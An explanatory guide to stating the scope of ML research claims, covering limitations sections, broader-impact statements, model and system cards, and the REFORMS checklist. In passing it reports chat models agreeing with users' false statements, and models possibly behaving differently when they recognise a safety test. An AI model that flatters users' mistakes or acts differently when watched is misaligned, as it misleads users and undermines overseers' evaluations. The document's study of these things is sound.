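> We tested four chat models from two families, in their March versions, on 500 single messages in English. In Section 5 we explain why we expect the same result in other chat models trained on human approval ratings. We do not expect it in models trained to correct users, and we make no prediction for language models not trained for conversation. The result may weaken in long conversations, where a user's mistake can contradict something the model wrote earlier. Every prompt begins with "I'm pretty sure that", so our percentages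 may be too high for users who sound less certain. Only two developers made these models, so our average is not a reliable estimate for chat models in general. If the developers withdraw the March versions, nobody will be able to repeat the test exactly.

The new version has 139 words, the median length of a limitations section at both conferences in 2025. It contains no new results, and the argument for the target population stays in Section 5, where the ban on new analysis doesn't apply.

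## Broader-impact statements

A broader-impact statement describes how a piece of research might affect society. Researchers don't have to explain in it how far their evidence generalizes. But nearly every effect they predict would occur outside the experiment, so their prediction assumes that the result holds there too. As a result, researchers can easily broaden a claim in an impact statement without noticing.

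### What NeurIPS required in 2020

NeurIPS began requiring authors to provide "a balanced perspective" and told them to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The broader-impact statement went on extra pages after the main text, so it took no space from it.

The NeurIPS FAQ suggested covering possible benefits, possible negative consequences, and what might happen if the system failed. A theoretical paper with no foreseeable effect on society could include the ready-made sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" or state that the discussion was not applicable.

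A poor broader-impact statement could not by itself get a paper rejected, but NeurIPS reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, for example if a method's main purpose was to injure people.

### The checklist item that replaced the statement

In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues dropped the separate section. Authors could now discuss possible harms wherever the discussion fitted best, and a checklist question asked whether they had. The discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) point out that authors could fill the extra page with anything, so a paragraph on harms took space they could have used for, say, another experiment. Hundreds of authors still wrote a separate statement that year.

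The question in NeurIPS's 2022 checklist covered only negative impacts. Item 10 in the 2026 template also covers positive ones, but the version on the NeurIPS website still covers only negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". Here "scope" means the paper's subject, not how far its findings extend.

Under item 10, authors should consider harms in three situations. If the authors of the four-model study released their 500 prompts as a test for chat models, they might think of these:

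- **The technology works as intended.** Developers train their models to pass the test, and the models begin to contradict users who are right.
- **People use it as intended, but it gives wrong results.** A model passes the test but goes along with mistakes in long conversations. A school chooses it as a tutor because of its score.
- **Somebody misuses it.** A company uses the test to find the most flattering model, hoping to keep lonely customers talking.

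The second situation is the most closely related to scope, since the school is harmed by relying on a result outside the conditions in which it was tested. Authors who have listed those conditions in their limitations section have already written much of what the broader-impact statement needs to say about this situation.

NeurIPS says authors should mention a harm if there is a direct path to it, such as from a better image generator to deepfakes. They needn't mention that a general method for training neural networks would also speed up the training of deepfake models. The 2022 guidance added that foundational research can have societal impacts too and that authors should pay special attention to vulnerable communities, but the 2026 template includes neither point.

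### ICML's ready-made statement

ICML still requires a separate statement. Its 2026 call for papers describes the statement in the same words NeurIPS used in 2020, and it again goes at the end of the paper, outside the page limit.

The call also includes a two-sentence statement that authors may copy if their work has only the well-established effects of progress in machine learning. In it, they state that their goal is to advance the field and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that the statement will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review.

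The ready-made text isn't enough for every paper. Under ICML's ethics guidance, authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. Position papers, which argue for a point of view, don't need a statement because ICML expects authors to explain the impact in the paper itself.

Nobody appears to have counted how many ICML authors use the ready-made text. A rough count would be easy because the wording is fixed and the accepted papers are public, but a simple search would miss authors who rephrased the text.

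Readers learn nothing about a paper from this text, but it can't mislead them about the scope of a finding. Authors who take the task seriously and predict specific effects are more likely to overclaim.

### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the broader-impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. They assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 statements, about 10% of the total, as opting out. This count includes 45 of 74 ambiguous cases, so the share depends on judgement, but it would still be below 12% if all 74 were opt-outs.

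The average statement was 169 words long and the median 138, about the same as a typical limitations section at the ACL conferences. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Authors' engagement depended heavily on their subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length |
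|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors favoured good news. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained a synonym of "limitation". The researchers call the method a crude proxy, because an author who writes that a system could be used in hospitals probably means this as a benefit without using a word for "positive". The 37% is also a poor guide to how many authors considered the limits of their evidence, since they may have done so elsewhere in the paper.

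Ashurst and colleagues also cite two smaller studies. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 of the statements and found bias as a theme in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Some authors left out negative impacts or denied that there were any. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed NeurIPS authors and found that just under half had spent less than an hour on their statements.

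Authors also interpreted the task in different ways. Some wrote only about effects on their technical field, and others only about effects in the next six months or so. Limiting predictions to a period is one part of stating their scope.

### How an impact statement widens a claim

Suppose the authors of the four-model study wrote this statement:

> Language models agree with users' mistakes. As more people turn to them for medical advice, this will spread dangerous false beliefs. Our findings will help developers build more truthful assistants.

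It names a harm and a benefit, and most reviewers would probably accept it. But the authors are relying on several things they didn't test. (Assume that none of their prompts was about health.)

| Words in the statement | What the authors tested | What the words assume |
|---|---|---|
| "Language models" | Four chat models from two families | Other models behave the same way |
| "medical advice" | False statements on other subjects | Models are just as agreeable about health |
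| "will spread" | The March versions | Later versions will behave the same way |
| "dangerous false beliefs" | Whether the models agreed | People believe a model that agrees with them |
| "will help developers" | No remedy | Developers can fix the problem once they know about it |

The authors could make these assumptions even after narrowing their abstract to "four chat models". Item 1 of the NeurIPS checklist covers claims in the abstract and introduction, so they could honestly answer "Yes" to it and leave the impact statement unchanged. ICML's 2026 call is broader and requires experiments or theory to support all claims. A reviewer could apply this to the impact statement, but few predictions about society would meet that requirement.

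Restricting the statement to the tested sample would defeat its purpose, because authors should warn of a serious harm before anyone has proved that it happens. They can do this by making the prediction conditional and naming the steps they haven't tested:

> In our test, four chat models from two families usually agreed with false statements. If chat models also do this when people describe symptoms or medicines, they could reinforce dangerous mistakes. We did not test medical questions or measure whether agreement affects what people believe. Developers could use our prompts to test other models for the same problem, but a good score would not guarantee that a model corrects users in long conversations. Companies could also use the prompts to select models that flatter their customers.

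This version has 88 words, about half the 2020 average. Replacing "will" with "could" in the original would not have been enough, since "language models could spread false beliefs" is still about all language models.

Predicted benefits usually need stronger evidence than predicted harms. If the warning about medical advice is wrong, a developer may waste a few days on tests, but patients could suffer if a hospital believes an unsupported promise that a model is truthful. An exaggerated warning can also do harm, as can a speculative caveat in a limitations section.

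### Reflection or boilerplate?

In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) defend this kind of reflection by arguing that research can affect people's lives when applied. They want authors to put their work in context, describe its risks as well as its benefits, and consider how to reduce those risks. They describe the 2020 requirement as an experiment the field could learn from.

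*Atomist or Holist?* (2022), an article on how different disciplines discuss AI ethics, adds that data scientists can no longer presume that their research will do more good than harm. It also recommends impact statements as a kind of layman's guide to new technology. If laypeople read them, the assumptions in the table above matter more, because they are the readers least likely to check the experiments.

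Some evidence suggests that authors used the opportunity. Three quarters of the theory papers in 2020 included a real statement, although NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could skip it. In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, some supporters of the requirement said the thinking was the most valuable part. The survey also found that 16% of respondents had sought outside help.

Critics see a form that most authors can complete without thinking. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes ICML's ready-made text as boilerplate. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, who support such requirements, list several causes of weak statements:

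- Researchers find it very hard to foresee the uses of their work, especially if it is foundational.
- There was no established way to write a statement, and NeurIPS had not explained exactly what it was for.
- A good statement takes time, and authors will prefer to spend that time on the paper if the statement hardly affects acceptance.

The last of these is the hardest to fix with better guidance. Ashurst and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from the 2020 statements, which didn't have to meet any standard of quality. However, they had only one year of data, when authors had few examples to follow. A short statement isn't always a bad one, since a theorist who wrote "Not applicable" may have been following the instructions.

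None of these studies measured whether writing a statement changes the research. The nearest evidence is about ethics flags, which reviewers use to send a paper to ethics review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had flagged and that were then rejected or withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of them and compared each with the original:

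| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims, limitations or the discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The researchers did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so even the 76 may have changed for other reasons. The count also excludes authors who abandoned a project because of a flag.

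Nishi and colleagues don't count new wording as a change to the research. That is reasonable if the objection is that a dataset violates people's privacy, because adding a paragraph about privacy doesn't remove anyone's data. But if the objection is that a claim is too broad, rewording the claim can solve the problem completely. Authors may have narrowed their claims in some of the 153 papers, but the study doesn't count these separately.

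Their own limitations section contains a good short statement of scope. They studied only ICLR, but expect the same mechanisms at other leading AI conferences because the cycle of review, reply and decision is similar. They add that the mechanisms may be more or less common elsewhere, so the 17% may not apply to NeurIPS or ICML.

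## Model cards

Researchers writing an impact statement have to guess how other people might use their research. In a model card, developers can state which uses of a model they intend and which they advise against, and report how its performance varies across conditions or groups of people.

### The nine sections of the template

Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections, which developers can adapt to their model:

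| Section | What developers write | What readers learn about scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Which version the rest of the card describes |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and out-of-scope uses | Where the developers do and don't want people to use the model |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance | Where the results might not hold |
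| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Which kinds of error the results cover |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, processing | The tested sample |
| Training data | The same details or, if these are secret, at least the mix of groups | Which groups the model may have learned little about |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | How performance varies within the tested sample |
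| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and attempts to reduce them | Which uses are especially risky |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, the ideal test data | What the developers didn't test |

Developers can define the intended use as broadly or narrowly as they like. For example, a model might be intended for recognising plants worldwide, or only in the Pacific Northwest. The template doesn't require evidence that the model works for every listed use, so an intended use can resemble a target population without being justified.

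Developers list out-of-scope uses, which are uses people might try but the model isn't suited to. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Users can easily check whether their texts are long enough.

In the section on factors, developers first list the factors they expect to affect performance, then the ones for which they report results, and they explain any difference between the lists. Skin type matters for face detection, for instance, but the developers may have no test photos labelled by skin type. Readers then know that performance may vary with skin type and that the developers haven't measured by how much. In a COG statement, authors would mention such a factor as a possible limit.

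The evaluation data should represent typical uses but also include harder cases. For a workplace where the staff have similar backgrounds, Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the model on people like the staff and separately on others, such as children and the elderly.

Developers then break down the results by each factor and by combinations of factors. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card covers a program that detects smiles in photos. The program missed real smiles more often in men than in women, but among older men, an unusually large share of the smiles it reported were false.

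Mitchell and colleagues tested the program in the sample card on photos of celebrities and explained only that they chose the dataset as a "basic proof-of-concept". The intended uses include finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people, but the card contains no reason to expect the same results with ordinary snapshots.

### A short card for an invented classifier

Suppose a company releases YesNo 1.2, a program that listens to a caller and decides whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Its card might look like this:

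| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Automated phone calls in English, such as confirming an appointment |
| Out-of-scope use | Services whose callers are mostly aged 70 or over; calls in which a mistake could harm someone |
| Factors | We report results by age. Accent and background noise probably matter too, but our recordings have no labels for them. |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 recorded answers, 900 from callers under 70 and 100 from older callers. Half the answers in each group are "yes". |
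| Accuracy, all callers | 91.5% (915 of 1,000) |
| Accuracy, under 70 | 95% (855 of 900) |
| Accuracy, 70 and over | 60% (60 of 100) |

If the card gave only the first accuracy figure, a care home might buy the program so that residents could confirm deliveries of medicine. The home would expect about nine correct answers in ten but get about six, and tossing a coin would get five. The 60% figure comes from only 100 recordings, so its 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, but even 70% would be far below the average.

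The average also depends on which callers the company recorded. With 500 callers from each age group, the same program would have an average accuracy of 77.5%. With the results by age, the company can see that older callers belong under out-of-scope use.

An average can also hide a high rate of one kind of error. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images, it was 87% accurate but found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time.

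The results differed only slightly across patients' demographics and other recorded details. A card with accuracy for every group would therefore have missed the problem, and the developers would have needed to report the two kinds of error separately. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for groups that nobody had labelled. This could help with a weakness of the template, which relies on developers to think of the relevant factors themselves.

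### One model or a whole method

A model card covers the use of one model, but the claims in a paper are usually about a method or a class of models. Suppose the company trained YesNo 1.2 with a new technique for ignoring background noise, and its researchers wrote in a paper that the technique "makes speech recognition reliable on any phone line". They could publish the complete card above without changing this sentence, because the card describes only YesNo 1.2, while the sentence covers any speech model trained with the technique. To support the sentence, they would have to train other models and test them on other phone lines.

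With the card, they could also truthfully answer "yes" to the NeurIPS checklist item on documenting released models, but their answer to item 1, on claims, would still be wrong.

The four-model study didn't release a model, so it has no model card. It could still use the cards of the models it tested. If the developers report how they trained each model, the study can check whether all four learned from human approval ratings, as its argument for generalizing assumes.

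### How developers have filled in their cards

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. Most later studies have examined whether developers fill in the sections at all.

The best-known study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), uses data that are now old. It analysed Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models, as it was in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Developers who reported test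 results tended to give averages for a whole dataset, like the 91.5% for YesNo.

Three newer studies used different methods:

- Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people check the cards of 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral.
- Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards for a variety of models.
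- Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used software to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

| Study | Cards with limitations | Cards with evaluation details | Cards with out-of-scope uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 17.4% | 15.4% | Not counted for all cards |
| Kadasi and colleagues | About 4% | About 26% | About 1% |
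| Mamirov and colleagues | Often present, rarely detailed | Over 90% | About 60% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 16.7% | No reliable figure | Not counted |

The figures don't form a trend, because the studies sampled different models and counted different things. Mamirov and colleagues counted a section as present even if it was superficial. They also found 97 different headings for usage information, so software that searches for particular headings or keywords could easily miss some of it.

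In the newest study, Erfan and colleagues report that none of their 97,940 records contained an intended use. That is hard to believe, since about 15% of the cards that Kadasi's team read by hand had some information on direct use. Erfan's team acknowledges that limits in the software may have influenced which fields appear. Their comparisons between models are probably more reliable. They found technical limitations recorded for 49% of models with links to both a paper and a dataset, and for only 7% of those with neither.

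Kadasi and colleagues also tested the models on their own datasets. About 60% of the cards contained no performance score. Among models with a usable score, about 88% did worse than their cards reported. The researchers conclude that developers overstate performance. But most cards don't identify the original test data, so a developer may have reported an accurate score for film reviews, for example, that didn't carry over to tweets.

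One of the popular models that did poorly, german-sentiment-bert, was built for German, but the test consisted of English tweets. Its result shows what happens when people use a model outside its scope, and has little to do with whether the developer exaggerated.

The models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.41 on a new set of 1,000 Reddit comments, compared with an average of 0.74 reported on their cards. Part of the gap may be because the people who labelled the comments often disagreed about the right answer. Even so, users who chose a model by its published score would have needed to know what kind of text the model had been tested on.

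### Do better cards attract more users?

Liang and colleagues tried to measure what developers gain from a detailed card. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers tracked these models' weekly downloads for three weeks before and after the cards were added, and compared them with the downloads of 92 similar models.

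After 16 of the models received cards, their downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the other 26 rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group (2.4%). The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the smaller batch received its cards. With so few models, the 29% rise could be partly due to chance.

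*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026), a much larger study, has since found that popular models have longer cards. It compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%. The researchers didn't change any cards, so they can't tell whether good documentation attracts users or whether developers put more effort into documenting models that already have many users.

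Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's value as a statement of scope, because a useful card can lead people not to download the program. For example, the care home might read the card for YesNo 1.2 and decide not to use the program.

### System cards

Leading AI developers now publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as descriptions of the properties and risks of AI systems. A system includes the model and the software around it, such as filters. However, developers often use "model card" and "system card" for the same kind of document.

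The longer format leaves room to explain whether a test result applies to other versions or settings. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) treats most of the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, because Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel to answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This explanation is close to a generality statement because it includes the tested model, a second model to which the results should apply, a reason, and exceptions.

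Two products that share a model can also need separate test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of how often Fable refuses such tasks would therefore not show how often Mythos does, but a test of mathematical ability might apply to both.

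Test results can depend on the settings used, even within a single product. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but combining the results would be misleading, because the safety figures don't show how the model behaves when it reasons for longer, and the capability figures don't describe a typical conversation.

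*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports results from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. When the surrounding software split each task into parts and combined the answers, the share of safe answers fell by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper recommends a table with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each configuration.

Many published results lack basic information about settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

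### From tests to real use

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI states that its results come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise. Developers choose many test prompts for being difficult or hostile. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out that such prompts are very rare in real use, so a failure rate on them doesn't indicate how often users will see a failure.

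OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards, which means about 466 violations per million outputs. It based the estimate on the kinds of conversations people had with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and assumed that people would use the new model in much the same way. OpenAI could check the estimate after release, and the paper on simulating deployment recommends that developers publish both their predictions and the later checks in their system cards.

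A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. If these mentions are much more common in the tests, the tests may be unrealistic, and their results may not carry over to real use. The report adds that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of mentions doesn't prove that the results will carry over.

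### Keeping a card up to date

Developers may rely on an older model's results when they release a new one. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic relies partly on its earlier judgment that Claude Fable 5 posed a very low risk of acting against its developers' intentions. It reports that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and that tests had revealed no new concerns of this kind. This comparison is reasonable, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

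Readers may also need to read several documents to find the scope of one result. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the entry for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, and other models have updates marked with dates.

Small corrections to a model card can change what a result covers. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test, from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who cited the first version might have attributed a result to the wrong configuration or setting, so a citation should include the card's date as well as the model's name.

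## The REFORMS checklist for science that uses machine learning

A model card describes one model that people may want to use. REFORMS is for scientific studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a claim about something else, such as patients or voters. In *REFORMS*, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which many teams used the same dataset to predict how children's lives would turn out. The models' accuracy was evidence of how predictable such lives are.

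Papers that propose machine learning methods, including most NeurIPS papers, fall outside this definition because the method's performance is itself the claim. The reproducibility checklist by Pineau and colleagues has no question about the population, and Kapoor's team explains that methods researchers often just want a better score on a benchmark. They also exclude simulations, traditional statistical models that explain rather than predict, and commercial predictions such as whether a user will click an ad, where a pattern only has to hold within one company.

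### How 19 researchers agreed on 32 questions

Most of the 19 researchers had spoken at or organised a 2022 workshop on the reproducibility crisis in this kind of science. They came from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research. They started from the steps of a typical machine learning project and consulted three older checklists, two of them medical. An online meeting convinced them that every item needed written guidance. After the meeting they edited the draft together, removed items that would apply to few studies, and separately flagged any that were unclear.

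"Consensus" here means that the people who wrote the form agreed on it. They describe no formal vote or outside panel. People who attend a workshop on a crisis also probably already believe that the crisis exists.

| Module | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Study goals | 3 | The population, why the authors chose it, and why they used machine learning |
| 2. Computational reproducibility | 5 | Data, code, computers, instructions, and a script that reproduces the results |
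| 3. Data quality | 7 | Sources, sampling, the outcome, sample size, missing data, representativeness |
| 4. Data preprocessing | 3 | Exclusions, impossible values, changes to the raw data |
| 5. Modeling | 6 | Types of model, testing, selection, tuning, comparisons |
| 6. Data leakage | 3 | Whether information from the test reached the model |
| 7. Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Measures of performance, error estimates, statistical tests |
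| 8. Generalizability and limitations | 2 | Where the findings should and shouldn't hold |

For each question, authors give the page or section with the answer, or explain why they left the answer out. In their *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues don't insist on strict adherence and let authors and referees decide which items matter for a study. The paper's title also became less strict, changing from "reporting standards" in the 2023 preprint to "recommendations" when *REFORMS* appeared in Science Advances in May 2024.

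### The questions about scope

Six of the 32 questions deal directly with scope:

| Item | Wording | Matching part of a generality statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | "Population or distribution about which the scientific claim is made" | The target population |
| 1b | "Motivation for choosing this population or distribution" | None |
| 3b | "Distribution or set from which the dataset is sampled" | None (psychologists put this in the method section) |
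| 3g | Why that set is "representative of the one about which the scientific claim is being made" | The grounds for generalizing |
| 8a | "Evidence of external validity" | The grounds for generalizing |
| 8b | "Contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold" | The limits |

Item 1a is more direct than anything in the NeurIPS checklist because authors can't answer it by pointing to an abstract that never names a population. But one of the model answers in the guidance, "US children aged between 12 and 18", covers only the people, whereas a COG statement also covers materials, procedures and historical period. An author who follows the example could leave out the period in which the claim should hold.

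**Item 1b** is about why the population is interesting or useful to study, though it is easy to misread as a request to justify generalizing. Kapoor and colleagues accept the answer that the researchers already had a dataset and chose a population to suit it. A good reason for studying American teenagers is not evidence that the teenagers in the dataset are typical.

Under item 3b, researchers report the sampling frame, which is the list or source from which they drew their sample. Under item 3g, they explain why the sample represents the population in 1a, for example by comparing the ages and incomes of the two groups. If the frame is unrepresentative, a larger sample reduces the margin of error but not the bias, so readers become more confident in a wrong estimate.

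A COG statement can also include a theoretical argument that the differences between sample and population don't affect the result. In REFORMS, that argument belongs under 8a. Separating the frame from the population achieves much of what Parker wanted from two linked statements, because readers can see what the data cover.

Item 8a covers evidence that findings hold in the target population and in any others. Researchers can offer results from new data or a theoretical argument, and the guidance cites the 2017 COG proposal for theoretical arguments. It doesn't include that proposal's instruction that readers treat claims of generality based only on theory as unsupported.

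What counts as evidence depends on the kind of claim, and *REFORMS* distinguishes three:

- A claim may be about a pattern in the world. In one study of US campaign emails from the 2020 election cycle, the median active sender used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them. To extend this figure, researchers would need emails from other elections.
- Some claims are about a particular trained model, such as one that forecast flu cases in a city from Google searches and other data. Researchers would have to test the same model in other years, since its accuracy may decline as people and technology change.
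- Others are about a way of training models. One team's procedure for assigning refugees to towns would have raised employment by roughly 40 to 70% in past data. The team recommended the procedure, not the model it had trained, so further evidence could come from models trained on other countries' or periods' data.

Item 8b is the closest match to a COG statement, and the paper's guidance on it again cites Simons, Shoda and Lindsay. However, the item does not require authors to close by declaring that they know of no other limits. If an answer to 8b names only rural hospitals as a limit, readers can't tell whether the authors expect the result to hold in children's hospitals or never thought about them. REFORMS also has no question about what a direct replication would have to keep the same.

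Two other items can narrow a claim without mentioning scope. Under item 4a, authors list the cases they excluded. For example, how well the spread of a social media post can be predicted depends heavily on how popular a post must be to enter the dataset. Under item 3d, authors define the outcome, which may stand in for what they want to study, as school grades do for academic performance.

The answers on scope are spread over several modules, and the form may end up in an appendix. Authors could copy their answers to 1a, 3g, 8a and 8b into one paragraph of the discussion, like a COG statement, so that more people would read them.

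### A completed form

REFORMS's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* uses a 2019 Science article by another team, Obermeyer and colleagues, to show how to fill in the form. The article examined racial bias in a commercial program that predicts patients' health needs. The program was biased because it predicted the cost of care and used that as a measure of health. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

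| Item | Answer on the form |
|---|---|
| 1a | Black and White adults in US health systems that use such programs (the paper doesn't state this explicitly) |
| 3b | All primary care patients on certain insurance contracts at the hospital from 2013 to 2015 |
| 3g | Not reported |
| 8a | The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the result |
| 8b | Not reported |

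The paper has much better evidence of external validity than most, yet two of the questions on scope have no answer. Eight of the 32 items are marked "Not reported". Someone had to infer the population from a remark about how widely hospitals use such programs, though these gaps don't make the finding doubtful. The manufacturer's patients all had commercial insurance, so the national test provides less evidence about people with public insurance.

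Where the paper had no answer, the form includes an invented one. The invented answer for 8b is that the study applies only to 2013–2015 and that the bias "might increase or decrease" later. This is a weak example to follow because no later result could contradict it. A better answer would name a change that should reduce the bias, such as Black and White patients with the same illnesses starting to receive equally expensive care.

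### Records from one hospital, answered badly and well

Suppose researchers train a model on some of the records of St Anne's, an invented city hospital, and test it on the rest. In their abstract they write that it "predicts readmission in patients", meaning a return to hospital within 30 days. When the model flags the 20% of test patients it rates as highest risk, it catches 60% of those who return. Flagging the same number at random would catch 20%.

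| Item | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Population | Patients. | Adults leaving general wards in large city hospitals in our country, under the current discharge rules. |
| 1b. Motivation | Readmission is an important problem. | These hospitals must decide which patients a nurse should phone after discharge. We had access to the records of one of them. |
| 3b. Sampling frame | Hospital records. | All 20,000 adults discharged from general wards at St Anne's from 2021 to 2023. |
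| 3g. Representativeness | Our dataset is large. | Age, sex and length of stay are close to the national averages for such hospitals. Our patients live nearer to the hospital, so they may return more readily. |
| 8a. External validity | The model did well on test data it had never seen. | At a second city hospital, the same model caught 45% of readmissions. We have not tested a third. |
| 8b. Where it should fail | Our results may not generalize. | We expect worse results in rural hospitals, where patients may be readmitted elsewhere and our records would not show it. |

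In the bad answer to 8a, the test patients came from the same hospital and years as the training patients. It is the most tempting bad answer because it sounds like evidence, but Kapoor and colleagues call such testing internal validation and reserve "external" for data from a different set.

With the good answers, the researchers can no longer defend the phrase "in patients". They could write that the model "caught 60% of readmissions at the hospital where we trained it and 45% at a second". The drop means they shouldn't promise 60% to a third hospital, and they can't promise 45% either, since two hospitals are too few to show how much the figure varies. The answer to 8b also shows that the outcome is narrower than readmission, because the model predicts only a return to the same hospital.

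### Data leakage

The claim could still be wrong even if all the good answers were true. Suppose one of the model's inputs is the patient's final bill, which both hospitals issue 60 days after discharge. The bill includes the cost of any second stay, so the model can identify readmissions from large bills. But the nurse needs the prediction on the day the patient goes home, before the final bill exists, so the model may be useless at St Anne's as well as in other city hospitals.

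This is *data leakage*, in which a model gains access during training or testing to information it shouldn't have. It creates a link between the inputs and the outcome that won't exist in the population the claim is about. Module 6 covers three forms:

- **Test data used in preparation or training (6a).** Researchers who study rare outcomes sometimes add copies or imitations of the rare cases. If they do this before separating the training and test data, nearly identical cases can end up in both. Vandewiele and colleagues found this mistake in 21 papers on predicting premature birth.
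- **Related cases on both sides (6b).** If one patient's scans are in both sets, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease.
- **Inputs that give away the answer (6c).** A prominent paper on predicting high blood pressure included the use of blood pressure drugs as an input. The US company Epic made a similar mistake with a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by including whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

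Testing the model at a second hospital would help to expose the second form, since none of that hospital's patients were in the training data. It wouldn't expose the use of the final bill as an input, because both hospitals calculate bills in the same way, so excellent results there would be worthless as evidence for 8a. Finding such an error requires checking when each input becomes available.

A survey by Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected hundreds of papers in 17 fields. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, they suggest that this is partly because existing checklists and model cards don't address it. They had already designed a shorter form, the model info sheet, to detect leakage. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), an examination of twelve prediction papers found leakage in a third of them,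 and info sheets could have prevented every case. That judgement was made in hindsight, though, and an author who doesn't realise that a bill includes later costs might make the same mistake when filling in the sheet.

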